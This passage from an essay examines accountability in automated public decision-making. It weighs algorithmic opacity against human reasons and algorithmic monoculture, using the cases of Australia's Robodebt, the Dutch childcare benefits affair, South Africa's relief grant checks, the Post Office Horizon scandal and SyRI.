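Training a model also forces people to state what they want. A police force that trains its hiring model on arrests will favour applicants likely to make arrests over those likely to win a neighbourhood's trust, and a court can ask why the force chose that goal. The purpose of an ordinary rule can be harder to identify. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American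 housing authorities put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent when allocating assistance, and that the authorities' reasons were hard to recover afterwards.

Kleinberg and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call experiments on human deciders impossible. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, had already run one with Marianne Bertrand, published in 2004. They sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. The experiment exposed bias across many employers, but it could not show whether a particular applicant was rejected because of her name. Rerunning a model with an applicant's recorded race changed can sometimes show this, but the test can also mislead. A model that isn't given race may use a neighbourhood or a school as a stand-in, and changing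 the recorded race would then have no effect on the result.

The larger difficulty is access, because someone has to store the model and its training data and let the applicant's side use them. Kleinberg and colleagues say this needs new legal requirements, and warn that without them discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. A system that retrains constantly may leave no copy of the version that made the decision. Owners also resist disclosure. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy for years in the dispute over a €10 phone contract, and the judge in the nH Predict case did not order UnitedHealth to hand over the program's code or data. A claimant cannot call an algorithm as a witness, and if nobody outside the company may run it, it has none of the advantages that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

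### Questioning a person

A person who makes a decision can answer questions about it and change her mind in response. In the United Nations University essay *Rational Opacity* (2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, concedes that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. He thinks this is a change for the worse, because people can question a flawed human judgement and eventually overturn it, whereas an AI system can make millions of decisions a day, more than the usual means of appeal can handle.

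Giving a reason can also constrain a person's later decisions. When researchers repeated the experiment with the faces and later asked participants to choose again, the participants tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. Similarly, a manager who says he rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face awkward questions if he then hires somebody with less. A separate program that explains an opaque model does not constrain the model in this way. Human reasons are therefore a more reliable guide to the next decision, but the first applicant may still have received a false one. The manager's stated reason also constrains him only if somebody compares his decisions.

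People can be blamed, and fear of blame can make them careful. Zerilli and his co-authors answer that people need this pressure because they have motives to behave badly, and software has none. That may be true of the software, but the office that bought it has a budget to meet, which can give it such a motive. Vallor and Vierkant's demand for someone whom the victim's anger can affect therefore applies to the office, whether people or software make its decisions.

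Even without AI, a claimant often has no one who can explain a decision. Someone who phones a benefits office and hears only that "the rules don't allow it" is hardly better off than someone facing a screen. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* therefore rejects the comparison with a single human mind, since bureaucracies already made most decisions about credit, jobs and benefits. Because bureaucracies can be arbitrary and cold, the law often requires them to use the right information, give reasons and hear challenges. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that we require reasons because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. On this view, the opacity of human minds justifies the safeguards, so it is not a reason to exempt software from them.

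Zerilli could accept most of this, since he wants the same standard for human and AI decisions. The remaining disagreement is about whether a reason need only justify a decision or must also give the grounds on which it was made. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. A claimant who wants her rent paid would probably agree. But an office can often find a respectable justification for a refusal it made on other grounds, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what those grounds were.

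### One mistake for everyone

A national system can harm more people than a prejudiced caseworker can, because it can repeat one mistake across a whole population rather than a single caseload. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, an American who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

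Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one reliable borrower in 1,000. If they share a model, all three will refuse the same one in ten, and applying to another of them won't correct the mistake. Real lenders probably fall somewhere between. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found, on standard datasets for studying fairness, that sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out more often. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate for each user taken alone.

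Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger. If the number of jobs is fixed, rejecting one applicant means another gets the offer. If three candidates compete for two jobs and the rankings are random, each has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether the firms share a ranking or use different ones.

This does not apply to welfare, because a grant wrongly refused to one claimant does not go to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan note that if everyone above a fixed score succeeds, using a variety of algorithms will let more people through. They also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm, and this point does apply to welfare. Three thousand people refused for the same bad reason form a pattern, and one correction could help them all if somebody in charge wants to make it.

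### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a simple calculation to accuse people of being overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures typically covered a whole year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated a mismatch with the income people had reported as a sign of overpayment.

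A hypothetical case shows the fault. A woman works for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other half, during which she correctly reports no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the calculation implies that the office overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

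Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a welfare recipient might have needed payslips from several years earlier to prove that she did not owe an alleged debt. Staff had previously investigated mismatches in income records themselves, about 20,000 a year. After the scheme shifted that work to recipients, the number rose to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

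The averaging method was easy to understand, since it only required dividing by 26, and people in government knew that it was legally doubtful. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. His ruling bound the government only in that case. The government did not appeal, and continued averaging until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The people receiving the letters knew much less. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters did not even give the number of the helpline that dealt with the scheme.

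A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. The following year, the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. In 2025 the national anti-corruption commission, after first declining to act, agreed to investigate six people, and the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Matthias's problem did not arise, because people had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires, though it took public inquiries and years of litigation to establish what they had known.

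### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved a machine-learning model, but much of the harm came from a rule. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. The tax authority read the law as allowing it to reclaim the whole year's benefit from parents who could not show that they had paid their full share. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might owe all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to all clients of certain childminding agencies because they suspected the agencies of fraud.

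From 2013 the risk model scored applications and picked out those that staff should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and held that this was discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who received a flagged application got no information about why the score was high.

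The model's opacity mainly affected who came under suspicion and how long the bias went unnoticed, while the rule mainly affected how much they lost. If the authority had kept the rule but chosen whom to check by lottery, parents with a missing receipt would still have faced ruin, but foreign nationals would not have been more likely to come under suspicion. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the €300, the discrimination would have remained, but a flagged parent would have lost far less.

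Dutch authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Officials understood the rule, and one of the tax authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

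In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the election. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another.

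### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month, about $23. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that April 2022 regulations restricted applications to an online form and often treated the result of automated checks as final. These checks searched applicants' bank accounts for income and government databases for signs of employment.

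Neither check was hard to understand. One criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, so a loan from a friend or money held for a relative could count as income. The databases were also outdated and full of errors, and probably listed some unemployed people as having jobs. Applicants could appeal a refusal only online.

According to Gaffley, 16 million people received the grant at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated that 18.3 million were in need. Given what the software counted as income, this fall makes it likely that many people were wrongly refused. The number can't be determined from these figures, because some of the people who lost the grant may really have had an income.

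In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The ruling was directed at the regulations rather than at any particular official. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case. The government appealed, and Gaffley describes the case as awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal.

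### Opacity's share of the harm

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a kind of automation that turns existing rules into software without machine learning. Averaging and the deposit check are both examples. The chapter argues that this alone can make a decision seem to come from nobody and prevent people from raising anything the form doesn't cover. In one of its examples, an assessor for a state care programme recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee.

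Secrecy can make even simple systems opaque. Like the drivers in the Uber case, Australians who received debt letters and Dutch parents with blacked-out files could not follow the decisions against them. Disclosure would have helped them, but it would not have been enough for the Australian woman, who could have read the formula and still lacked her payslips. She would have been much safer if the office had been required to obtain the payslips before claiming a debt, even if its letter explained nothing. In the Australian case, the burden of proof therefore did more damage than secrecy, and automation multiplied that damage because each accusation took little effort to make.

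In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. The law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the postmasters had little access to the records that might have provided that evidence.

Well-documented cases in which a model's complexity alone blocked redress are hard to find, and the closest ones involve secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores, with warnings, although the company that produced them would not disclose how it weighted the inputs. In other cases, secrecy helped the people challenging the system. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim over performance scores calculated with a private company's secret formula, because the teachers had no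 way to check the scores, and the school district settled. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how it worked.

The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that complexity is harmless. Investigators could reconstruct Robodebt because its method was arithmetic and its memos were in plain English. Someone wrongly refused because of a complex model's output may never discover the mistake. If she does, her lawyer may prefer to argue about a missed deadline or a trade secret because that is easier to prove.

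Complexity probably does harm by making faults slower and more expensive to find. Carney needed only the papers from a single appeal to see what was wrong with averaging. If the debt had come from a model with 300 inputs, he would have needed the agency to rerun the model on altered records and an expert to interpret the results. Yet even though the fault was easy to understand, the scheme ran for another two years and eight months after he identified it.
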